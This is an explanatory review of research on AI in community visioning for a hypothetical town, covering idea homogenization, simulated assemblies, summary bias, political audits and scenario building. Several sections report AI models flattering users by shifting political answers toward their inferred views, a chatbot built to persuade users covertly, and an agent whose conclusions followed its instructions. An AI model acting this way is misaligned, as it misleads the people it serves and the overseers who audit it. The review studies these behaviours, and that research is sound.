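Some experiments found that AI kept or increased variety. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people and AI agents searched for answers together by guessing. People made significantly more unique guesses when AI was in the group, and did slightly better at the task. The AI agents also used more varied words when they worked with people. The AI may not have replaced people's ideas because it was an extra participant with different habits, and people kept making their own guesses.

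Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found that methods varied even when AI worked alone. Earlier, 73 teams of researchers had analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and had chosen very different methods. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, 20 times each. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses as Codex.

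An agent that analyses data can draw on a well-documented list of methods, but nobody has a comparable list of what a river town might become. The study also found that using varied methods didn't stop instructions from swaying the conclusion. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that endorsed it rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. A council could likewise ask for many different analyses of the riverside and still get the recommendation that its instructions favoured.

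### Why a second model may not help

Jiang and colleagues (2025), whose work Dhingra summarises, found that using several models adds less variety than residents might expect. When they asked a model the same open question repeatedly, it kept returning to the same ideas, and models that different companies had trained separately also gave similar answers. The researchers called this the "Artificial Hivemind".

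A single user can easily miss this similarity. Dhingra notes that current models tend to put several viewpoints into one answer instead of varying their answers between replies. A Ferrisford resident who asks about the riverside may therefore get a balanced list with homes, a park and workshops, and not realise that all the neighbours got the same list.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) traces the similarity to how developers build models. A model that learns to predict the next word favours common continuations. Its training text also contains far more from some languages and cultures than from others, so the ideas it presents as normal come mostly from those languages and cultures. Further training on human preferences makes answers more helpful but reduces variety in style. People then pick up habits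 from the text they read and write with AI. The paper cites research that found less variety of style on Reddit and in scientific writing as AI use spread, although it's hard to separate AI's effect from other influences on how people write online.

Carichon and colleagues tested whether better prompts could move models away from their usual answers. They wrote 81 briefs, from designing an irrigation system to promoting diversity at a university. Each brief had a plain version and six with an added adjective, ranging from usual to surprising for the subject. They gave these to five models with 25 different prompts, many of which followed methods that designers use to get past their first ideas.

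The prompts improved individual ideas. Short prompts that asked for wild or unconventional ideas outside the usual categories raised novelty more than most of the elaborate design methods did. But the models' answers remained similar to each other, and their most frequent keywords were heavily weighted towards digital and technological solutions.

This lean towards technology could distort a vision. Suppose Ferrisford's council asks how to make life less lonely for older residents in 2050. A model might suggest a neighbourhood app, sensors in the home and a virtual club, when residents would have asked for benches, a choir or the old ferry. Such a vision would offer the least to residents who rarely use technology. A phrase like "smart riverside" would also leave open the choice between homes and a park, just as "green, lively and open to all" does. Chwalisz and colleagues count technological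 paradise among the few ready-made futures in popular culture, and people would rely on it even more if a model kept suggesting it.

The evidence that the models lean toward technology is thin, however. It comes from lists of the 100 words each model used most, and the researchers didn't give the same briefs to people, who might also have proposed apps. In at least one prompt, the researchers asked for "futuristic" directions, which may have encouraged such answers. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also well behind today's best. A council can easily check for the problem by asking the model for ideas that need no new technology and comparing them with its first list.

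### Simulated residents and assemblies

Models that give similar answers may be poor stand-ins for absent people. Dong and Yakura tested this by telling three models the background of each writer in their study, including age, education, native language and politics, and asking the models to write metaphors as that person. Every simulated set was less varied than every human set, including the one from people who had started with AI ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most varied of the three models, reached about 75% of the diversity of people working alone.

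Dong and Yakura tried to close the gap by having the models write in the participants' native languages, which helped a little, and by raising the setting that makes a model's word choices more random. As randomness increased, diversity rose and then levelled off below the human range. Only one model got past that level, and by then about one word in seven was gibberish. A council that questions a synthetic population about 2050 could easily mistake the similarity of the answers for public agreement.

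In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) tested whether groups of AI agents can reason together as members of a citizens' assembly do. Groups of five agents discussed 12 topics from real assemblies, such as climate policy, health care and a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Flechtner compared the groups with surveys of 407 people who had taken part in those assemblies. Of the 11 group configurations, nine used a single model, such as GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, with or without extra reasoning, and two mixed models from different companies.

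The agents in each configuration discussed each topic under two sets of instructions. One told them only that they were in a citizens' assembly and should deliberate. The other also asked them to give reasons, consider other people's arguments, aim for the common good and avoid premature agreement. In a third condition, the agents answered the survey twice without discussion, which showed how much their answers changed anyway. With five repetitions of each combination, there were 1,980 runs.

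Flechtner didn't count agreement as success, because people can reason well together and still want different things. The study instead used the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which political scientists developed for human assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "flooding will get worse", and rank a few policy options. For each pair of participants, researchers then calculate two correlations, which run from −1 for opposite answers to 1 for matching ones. One correlation, *c*, compares the pair's ratings of the considerations, and the other, *p*, compares their rankings of the options. With *N* pairs, the index is:

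DRI = 1 − (2/*N*) × the sum of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs

A score of 1 means people agree about policy exactly as much as they agree about the considerations behind it. Flechtner gives −1 as the lowest score, although the formula allows lower ones.

For example, suppose three Ferrisford residents fill in the survey about the riverside:

| Pair | Match on considerations (*c*) | Match on options (*p*) | Gap |
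|---|---|---|---|
| Renter and shopkeeper | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Renter and walker | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Shopkeeper and walker | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The average gap is 0.3, so the DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.3, or 0.4. Most of the gap comes from the renter and the shopkeeper, who care about the same things but rank the options differently. Suppose they talk it through, and the match between their rankings rises to 0.6 while everything else stays the same. The average gap falls to about 0.17 and the DRI rises to about 0.67, even though the walker still disagrees with both of them.

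Software that scores justification, respect and engagement rated the agents' discussions 2.94 out of 4 on average, almost the same as the 2.98 for people at Europolis, a European deliberative poll. But the agents' DRI rose by only about 0.03 under the detailed instructions, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. Under the brief instructions, Flechtner couldn't reliably distinguish the change from zero. The agents' DRI rose most, by about 0.24, on the Fremantle bridge. It fell on Swiss health care and on begging in Uppsala, two topics on which people disagree more about values.

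Flechtner thinks the agents had too little disagreement to work through. The study measured diversity as the average distance between participants' survey answers. In the human assemblies, it fell from about 18.8 to 17.6. In the AI groups, it started at about 6.5, roughly a third of the human figure, and rose slightly. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting figure only to about 9.5.

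Part of this gap may come from the design. In most groups, all five agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, and Flechtner set randomness to zero so that others could reproduce the results. Flechtner therefore ran a pilot in which the agents had different personas. To create them, Flechtner sorted the real participants in three of the assemblies into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations, had a model describe each cluster's viewpoint, and gave one description to each agent.

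Across 60 discussions with two models, the personas raised starting diversity to 27.7, well above the human average, but the DRI still didn't improve. After the real assemblies on these topics, people agreed more about the considerations and especially about the options. The agents agreed more about the considerations, but their rankings of the options came no closer together. So a council that gave its imaginary teenagers different opinions couldn't be sure they would respond to arguments as real teenagers do. The pilot was small, though, and the agents were told to adopt their viewpoints "consistently", which may have discouraged them from changing their minds.

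The main study has limits too. Twelve topics are too few to say much about any one kind of question, and the overall gain in DRI is statistically uncertain. Five agents talking for two rounds are a poor match for an assembly that meets over several weekends. The models date from late 2025, and nobody had trained them for deliberation. Flechtner also cites research by Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025), who gave the survey to 54 models one at a time. The models did worse than people on average, but more than half did about as well.

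Flechtner is less convincing in arguing that these results also count against the Habermas Machine and the slates that Fish and colleagues designed. In both methods people supply the opinions and judge the statements, so the models don't have to change their minds like members of an assembly, though they must predict how people will rate a statement. Fish and colleagues tested these predictions directly, with fairly good results.

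More usefully, the same paper suggests that researchers could give people the DRI survey before and after they use the Habermas Machine. If their scores rose, that would be some evidence against Sætra's objection that people may only have accepted a convenient wording. Flechtner does not object to AI that translates, summarises information or prompts people to reflect, provided people still do the reasoning.

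### Minority views in summaries

Even if residents come up with all the ideas themselves, a model can leave some out when it summarises them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Half the questions had two clear sides, such as whether to accept more refugees, and half were open, such as how to change tipping. Each model summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time.

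To judge so many summaries, the researchers first asked 4,500 other people to write their own opinion and then rate a summary, partly on how well it reflected their view. General language models were poor substitutes for these human judges, so the researchers trained a small model on the human ratings. Its ratings matched people's better than the general models' did, but the correlation was still only moderate (about 0.48).

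The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways. For two of the questions, they collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. They also used software to pick out the most unusual tenth of the answers within each side or theme, such as one saying that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. The two methods identified almost entirely different people, because people often misjudge whether their view is rare.

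Summaries represented both kinds of minority less well. Across all ten questions, unusual answers scored about 0.036 lower than the rest on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap is small, but it's about half the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models, and it appeared in every model. It almost vanished when the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random, so it didn't arise merely from comparing a small group with a large one.

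The paper suggests a different cause for each kind of minority. People who feel outnumbered tend to write with less confidence or clarity, which makes their points easier to overlook. Rare ideas lose out because a model that looks for the main patterns gives them low priority. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither, which it could have done by, for example, rewriting hesitant opinions in a confident tone. The paper also lists sensitivity to the order of opinions as a finding, but its check of two models found that an opinion's place in the list had no consistent effect.

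The results show that AI summaries treat unusual views worse than common ones, but not that people would do better, because the study included no summaries written by people. Visions may be a harder case than most of the questions in the study. Eleven of the 18 models did worse on open questions than on two-sided ones, and the question of what Ferrisford should be like in 2050 is very open.

Giving a model more opinions to summarise doesn't solve the problem, because scores stopped improving at about 100 opinions. The paper proposes adding fairness rules that protect minority views and using the trained judge to teach models to write more representative summaries, but tests neither.

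After the model has summarised Ferrisford's four thousand answers, the council could also use the software that finds unusual answers to pick out the most unusual tenth for the planner to read in full. Reading these four hundred short answers would take a day or so, and they would probably include some of the requests for the ferry.

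## Studies of whose values AI brings to a draft

Even if a model's draft contained every resident's idea, including the ferry, it could still favour some hopes over others because of how a company built the model, and nobody in Ferrisford voted for that company. Researchers have tested which views current models favour, and whether people who use them start to favour the same views.

### Where a developer's choices enter

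*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes how a model acquires its political habits. A model is first trained to predict the next word. At that stage it may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", so developers train it on examples of questions with good answers. They then have people rank four to nine answers to the same question, and adjust the model to produce the kind of answer people ranked highly.

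The people who rank a model's answers need to know what a good answer to a political question looks like, so developers write rules for them. Once the model is in use, its developer can add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question) and filters that block some requests or change some answers. Another company may then build a consultation tool on top of the model, with its own instructions and questions.

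Each of these choices could change a different sentence in Ferrisford's vision:

| Where the choice enters | Possible sentence in the draft | What a different choice might give |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, mostly from places where families own houses | "Every family has a house with a garden." | "Families rent flats around shared courtyards." |
| Human ratings, from people who like cheerful answers | "Ferrisford is a vibrant, welcoming town." | "Ferrisford no longer loses its young people." |
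| Written rules that tell the model not to take sides | "The riverside balances homes and green space." | "On the riverside, homes come before a park." |
| A system prompt that asks for short answers | "Everyone can get around easily." | "The last bus leaves at midnight, and the ferry runs again." |
| A consultation tool that asks only about housing, transport and jobs | "The town has 400 new homes." | "The town is quiet enough to hear the river." |

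The council chooses the tool and can often write the questions put to it, but a reader of the draft can't tell which step produced a sentence. Timoneda says outside researchers usually can't either, because developers disclose only part of the process. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, traces geopolitical bias to the training that follows the first stage. If other leanings start there too, a company can change them fairly cheaply, because it can repeat the later training for each new release.

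### How audits compare models with people

Audits of a model's politics usually ask it questions that people have already answered. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the spread of models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center survey questions with the spread of Americans' answers. If 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans say yes to a policy, a model that always says yes has a distance of 0.2 from Democrats and 0.7 from Republicans. The leading models of the time were closer to educated, liberal Americans than to the public as a whole. One model's answers also varied much less than people's, with more than 99% approving of Joe Biden.

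Researchers audit models' cultural leanings in much the same way. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares four models' answers to 101 World Values Survey questions with people's answers, across 13 combinations of language and country. It tests whether telling a model which country to answer for brings its answers closer to those of people in that country.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked popular models for open-ended descriptions of prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and then identified the moral judgements in the descriptions. These judgements differed between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model. American models also differed from one another on progressive values. The researchers conclude that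 a model's stance appears to reflect the worldview of its creators. Their comparison can't establish that the creators intended this, because training text from the same region could have the same effect.

### Why forced choices can mislead

Many audits make the model choose from a fixed list of answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) examines a typical example, the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and no neutral option. A model that would normally set out both sides of an argument has to pick one, and the audit records that choice as the model's opinion.

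Letting the model decline to answer creates another problem, because researchers typically score a refusal as the midpoint of the scale. Timoneda gives the example of three systems that all average 5 out of 10 on abortion. One refuses to answer anyone, one gives everyone a balanced answer, and one gives liberals a pro-choice answer and conservatives a pro-life answer. A council buying a system could not distinguish between these three by their average scores.

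A model's answers to questions about principles may also be a poor guide to its practical decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models generally agreed most with left-wing parties. Barmettler then gave nine leading models official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. One refused almost every time. Most of the others agreed most with centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

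Two models voted no on most of the proposals, progressive and conservative alike. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48. Barmettler interprets this as an aversion to change, which would be a drawback in a model that helps write a vision. But a yes or no without explanation is still a forced choice. The results may also have been in the models' training data, which could explain how GPT-5.4 matched 47 of the 48 outcomes.

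Barmettler found no sign that a model's country of origin affected its answers to the questionnaire, which seems to contradict Buyl and colleagues. Both could be right, because Chinese and American models may give different answers about a Chinese dissident but similar answers about a minimum wage, and most of what goes into a town's vision is more like the minimum wage. The language of the question affected some models' answers. Mistral's model gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages on only half the referendums, while GPT-5.4 did so on 98%. If Ferrisford lets residents use their own languages, it should check that a Polish speaker and an English speaker who say the same thing get the same follow-up questions.

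### Leanings that depend on who is asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, which it learns partly because human raters prefer agreeable answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 answers from six models and varied only how the asker described themselves. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of questions when the asker gave no identity, 14% to 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and 85% to 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

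The researchers also asked the models who was probably asking them such questions, and 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the most divisive questions, the models identified the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted to hear 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure how a model adapts to its guess about who is auditing it. They don't dismiss the leftward lean, which appeared on all three of their questionnaires. A model's account of its own guesses may also be unreliable. Still, a planner who tells the model that Ferrisford is a conservative town could get a different vision from one who doesn't, even with the same survey answers.

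Timoneda tested for this in 7,500 conversations with six systems. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 answered everyone and moved towards each user's view. Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else, but it didn't adapt its position to theirs. Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives, whereas an older version had also moved towards liberals. All six systems adapted to users' views about pineapple on pizza, so those that didn't adapt on abortion were able to but had been trained or instructed not to.

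*川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, describes a Washington Post analysis that included some of the same models. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, but never the right-leaning side alone. This fits Timoneda's findings for GPT-5.5 if the model leans left when it doesn't know the user's views and shifts towards them once the user reveals them.

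An interviewer that mirrors people's views could affect a vision even if it favoured neither side overall. If one resident mentioned the park and a neighbour mentioned homes, each would hear good reasons for their own idea and come away surer of it. The council would then think the town was more divided than it had been before the interviews.

*IssueBench* (2025) comes closer to what a drafting model does. It combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates taken from real requests for writing help, which gives about 2.5 million requests for testing which side a model's writing favors. A town could run a very small version by having the model draft the riverside paragraph twenty times from the same invented answers, with the numbers for homes and the park swapped in half the drafts. If homes came first in all twenty, the preference would not have come from the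 residents.

### Whether people pick up the leaning

The best-known early experiment on this is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). In it, 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts and shifted their own views in a survey afterwards.

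The assistant was biased on purpose, so the experiment shows that a model's leaning can spread, but doesn't measure how much an ordinary model's would. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a newer study with a similarly opinionated assistant, points out that even a neutral one has to choose which examples and arguments to offer. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, found that their views moved towards the stance of an AI summary. They moved further when the summary was at the top of the page, where councils usually put it, than when it was in the middle.

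Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary assistants in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of these versions and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

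Readers who didn't know which versions involved AI thought the AI versions came from more confident and better educated people. On a 100-point scale, they also rated these writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme, their mood 9.6 points more optimistic and their anger 3.7 points lower. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their politics look more extreme, but warning them about this risk did not change how often they edited or which version they preferred.

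These distortions could mislead a council that offers residents AI help with their submissions. The former mill workers might sound less angry than they are, and the people who want homes might seem further apart from those who want the park than they are. The council could keep the original answers and read them first, which would also preserve what people who write badly said they hoped for.

### Persuasion on purpose

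A model instructed to persuade can have a much larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain had text conversations, typically 14 minutes long, about policies, including some that debaters had chosen as the easiest to argue for. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

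The AI's replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. A town could therefore limit the length of an AI interviewer's replies, although even with both limits the AI was as persuasive as a trained debater.

People rarely ask to be persuaded, though. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against the participant's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

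Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to detect and about a tenth the size of the open one.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in the covert group never saw it mentioned. But people who were likely to encounter more of these arguments were no more persuaded, so passing remarks may also have little effect. Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues think that a company would struggle to persuade people both strongly and secretly, and that outside auditors could detect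 an attempt from the chatbot's answers.

This is reassuring about everyday chatbots but less so about visioning, where the council has chosen the subject and residents have come to discuss it. A smaller test in the same study is a better guide. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert argument and about half that of the open conversation. Some of the shift remained three weeks later.

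None of these experiments tested a model that drafts a document for other people to adopt. Such a model could affect a town without changing anyone's opinion. For example, if the council approves a paragraph that puts homes first, planners will follow it in 2035.

### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models as the Model Spec. Timoneda notes that the December 2025 version covers political topics under headings that include "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said that the model should help users make their own decisions, and that instructions follow a chain of command from OpenAI to the developer of a tool and then to the user. Most guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override. A council that reads the Model Spec learns the model's defaults, but has to ask the maker of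 its consultation tool which ones were changed.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, which *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes as directly shaping how its model Claude behaves. Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. It tests this by making pairs of requests for opposing positions and comparing the answers. To check the grading, it had OpenAI's GPT-5 also grade the answers to 250 of the requests. GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

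Timoneda points out that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's 2025 post on its even-handedness test covers how to treat a user whose politics the model has guessed. A town also has the more basic problem of how much space to give each viewpoint. Equal depth would give the few dozen supporters of the mill as much space as the thousands who want homes or a park, while a proportional slate would give the mill's supporters almost none. Even-handedness doesn't settle which is fair, so the council has to decide and put its decision in the instructions.

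Governments also want to influence these choices. Timoneda notes that China's rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", while the European Union's AI Act imposes obligations on general-purpose models that concern transparency and large-scale risks, not political content. In the United States, the Trump administration's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Their developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

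In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these principles into their purchasing policies by March 2026. Vendors must supply documents about the model and a way for users to report biased output. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, bias test results and any changes made to comply with foreign rules. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

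Federal agencies have since applied the order to contracts. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that the draft contract terms were vague and hard to meet, 商傳媒 reports. The General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, nevertheless issued an AI clause around the start of October 2026. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work. The Pentagon issued guidance for its own buyers later in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

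The order doesn't bind a town that buys its own subscription, but it could affect the town if a company adjusts one model for all its customers. Its definition of neutrality is open to dispute, since it calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. A sentence about making Ferrisford welcoming to newcomers could look neutral to one official and ideological to another. The disclosure requirements are more useful, because people who disagree about bias can all read a system prompt. Ferrisford could copy those requirements into its own contract.

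### Remedies for developer influence

One remedy is to let the public write some of the model's rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports on a project that Anthropic announced in 2023. As *C3AI* (2025) describes it, members of the public proposed guidelines for an AI's behaviour and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote these by hand as principles, and trained a model on them. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

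The same paper objects that this lets the majority choose the principles for everyone. The rewriting also gave the researchers some of the influence that the project was meant to share out. *C3AI* notes that nobody had checked how closely such a model follows each principle. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes a successor that combines the public's wishes with rules from experts, which raises the question of who picks the experts. Even a perfect public constitution would come from a national or global public. It might require a model to respect local wishes, but the people of Ferrisford would still have to say what those were.

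A town could also compare drafts from several models. This would have exposed the differences that Timoneda found on abortion, and a sentence that appears in only one draft is worth rechecking. Agreement between the drafts is weaker evidence, because models from different companies often give similar answers. If every draft opens with a "vibrant" town square, that may simply reflect a shared tendency in the models. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, all three models made writers seem more extreme and more confident.

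A model that anyone can download lets the council reproduce a disputed draft and protects the council from unannounced changes like the one between the two versions of Grok. But open models have leanings and limits too. Gemma, for example, refused to take a position on abortion for anyone. Whoever installs the model and writes its instructions also gains influence, and in a town with one planner, that person may be a contractor.

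Publishing the instructions is the easiest remedy and fits the advice of Buyl and colleagues. Discover Magazine reports that they think neutrality probably can't be enforced and would rather make developers disclose the design choices that affect a model's stance. If Ferrisford's prompt asked for "an ambitious plan for growth", residents who wanted the town to stay small could object before the model wrote anything.

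A published prompt shows what the council asked the model to do, but the model may not do it. Röttger and colleagues added an instruction to preserve each writer's position, but this did not significantly reduce the drafts' tendency to make people look more extreme. They had more success using software to generate several drafts and pick those that distorted the writer's position less, but people liked the results less. A council that uses this method may have to defend a plainer draft to residents who preferred the other one.

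## Workshop studies of AI in scenario building

A model can write scenarios that aren't based on anything residents said, so it matters a lot which part of the work the council gives it. Planners have two standard methods, one that starts from the present and one that starts from a future people want, and they can use a model at several points in each.

### A grid of four futures

The oil company Shell made scenario planning well known. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi recount in *Polyscene* (2026) that Shell's planners described several futures in the early 1970s, from oil producers restricting supply to uninterrupted growth. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leaders had already worked through a scenario in which supply was disrupted.

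Planners now often use the grid of two uncertainties from *The Futures Toolkit*. Suppose Ferrisford's council wants to know whether 250 homes and a narrow park on the mill site would still make sense in 2050:

1. A group lists forces that could change the riverside, such as flooding, house prices, birth rates and where people work.
2. The group picks two that are important and independent, here flooding and where people work.
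3. It writes a short story for each of the four combinations.
4. It asks how the plan would fare in each story.

| | Most people work in town | Most people commute to the city |
|---|---|---|
| The river rarely floods | Workshops fill the old mill, and their owners want the land beside it. | Commuters buy up the riverside, which is empty on weekdays. |
| The river floods every few years | Firms move uphill, and reeds grow on the mill site. | Houses near the river lose value, and families who can afford to leave do. |

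The homes would sell well to commuters if the river stayed low. They would compete with workshops for land if people worked in town, and water would reach them in both flood scenarios. The council might therefore put the park on the low ground and a smaller number of homes higher up, which would work tolerably in all four scenarios.

A language model could help at every step. It could suggest forces that nobody in the room had thought of and write all four stories in seconds. Choosing the two uncertainties needs the most care, because it limits what the stories can be about. If a model chose population growth and new technology, it could write four lively stories in which the river never floods, and someone who read only the stories wouldn't know that flooding had been on the list.

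Abdelwahed and colleagues list the usual criteria for a good scenario. It should be plausible, though not necessarily likely, and internally consistent, and it should bear on the decision at hand and challenge people's expectations. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure, so that they aren't variations on one story. In a simplified version of the Shell exercise, a story in which the oil producers' cartel breaks up but its embargo stays in force would be inconsistent. Abdelwahed and colleagues cite research that found this kind of inconsistency to be common in scenarios from language models, even though the scenarios read smoothly.

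Their own software, Polyscene, uses explicit rules instead of a language model. An analyst writes down which events can happen and what each one changes, and the software finds every outcome that a limited number of events can produce. It produced eight scenarios when it started from the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. These covered all three wars that broke out among those countries in the next five years. The researchers published their rules after the wars, so the match is weak evidence of foresight. But people can inspect rules and point out a missing one, which is hard to do with a chatbot's reasons for choosing four stories. The drawback is that somebody has to reduce the subject to rules, which is easier for shipping routes than for what makes a town pleasant to live in.

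### Working back from a desired future

Backcasting starts with a future people want and asks how to get there. Teaching material from Aalto University in Finland describes it as working backwards from a desired end state, within the bounds of the possible. The residents who asked for the old ferry could do it like this:

- **2050:** The ferry carries 300 passengers a day.
- **2045:** An operator has a long contract and can afford a second boat.
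- **2038:** The council has built landing stages on both banks.
- **2030:** A summer trial with a hired boat has shown how many people would use a ferry.
- **2027:** The council keeps the old slipway out of any sale of the mill land.

The residents began with a hope for 2050 and ended with a proposal the council can accept or reject next year. They could use a model to find steps they had missed, such as a safety licence, to look for towns that have revived a ferry, and to produce arguments that the plan will fail. But the residents should write the first line themselves, because it states what they want. They would also have to check the model's figures, since it can produce an orderly plan even if hardly anyone would use the ferry.

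Most research has looked at models that write or illustrate a future, usually from a list of trends or ideas that people supplied. None of the workshops described below tested a model in backcasting.

### Stories written by a model

According to *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (2025), scenario planning can make people less overconfident, but organisations often avoid it because it is slow and takes a lot of resources. ChatGPT therefore appealed to planners almost as soon as it appeared. In *AI-assisted scenario generation for strategic planning*, Spaniol and Rowland (2023) offered reflections from practice rather than an experiment. They thought chatbots could provide useful raw material if the user knew how to prompt for it, but were unlikely to replace scenario writers.

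Public bodies were also cautious. In December 2023, the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) published a guide to "instant scenarios". OPSI called the techniques experimental and unproven, intended them only for experienced futurists, and warned that "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you". *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (Carlsen, 2024), a United Nations policy brief published the following May, still described using AI for long-term scenarios as uncharted territory.

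*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a workshop for the Swedish municipality of Borås in which ten managers from the local energy and environmental company worked on the future of recycling. The managers split into two groups, and each group chose one direction for each of seven themes from a table that offered two or three, such as cheap or expensive energy. A facilitator turned the choices into prompts for ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, which wrote a story for each group while the managers listened to a presentation. The managers then discussed the stories and helped to revise them.

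Six of the ten participants answered a survey in the following weeks. All six agreed that ChatGPT had added value, and five felt some ownership of the scenario they had helped create. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so the feeling of ownership may have come from choosing the directions, which doesn't require AI.

The published prompts and stories are more informative than the survey. The two groups' stories were similar partly because the groups had picked the same direction on four of the seven themes. The model also added judgements that were not in the prompts. In two of the study's four prompts, producers and private companies would manage most waste, with no indication of whether this works. In one of the resulting stories, the companies treat waste as a critical resource and design products that are easier to recycle. In the other, their takeover leads to poor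 coordination and inefficiency. The model apparently chose each outcome to match the tone of the other trends on the list.

Persson and colleagues similarly noticed that ChatGPT had presented at least one trend as good that some of the managers thought was bad, which started a useful discussion. The managers could object because they knew the recycling business. Ferrisford's residents might read that a private company runs the buses well in 2050 and not realise that the scenario favours one side of a debate.

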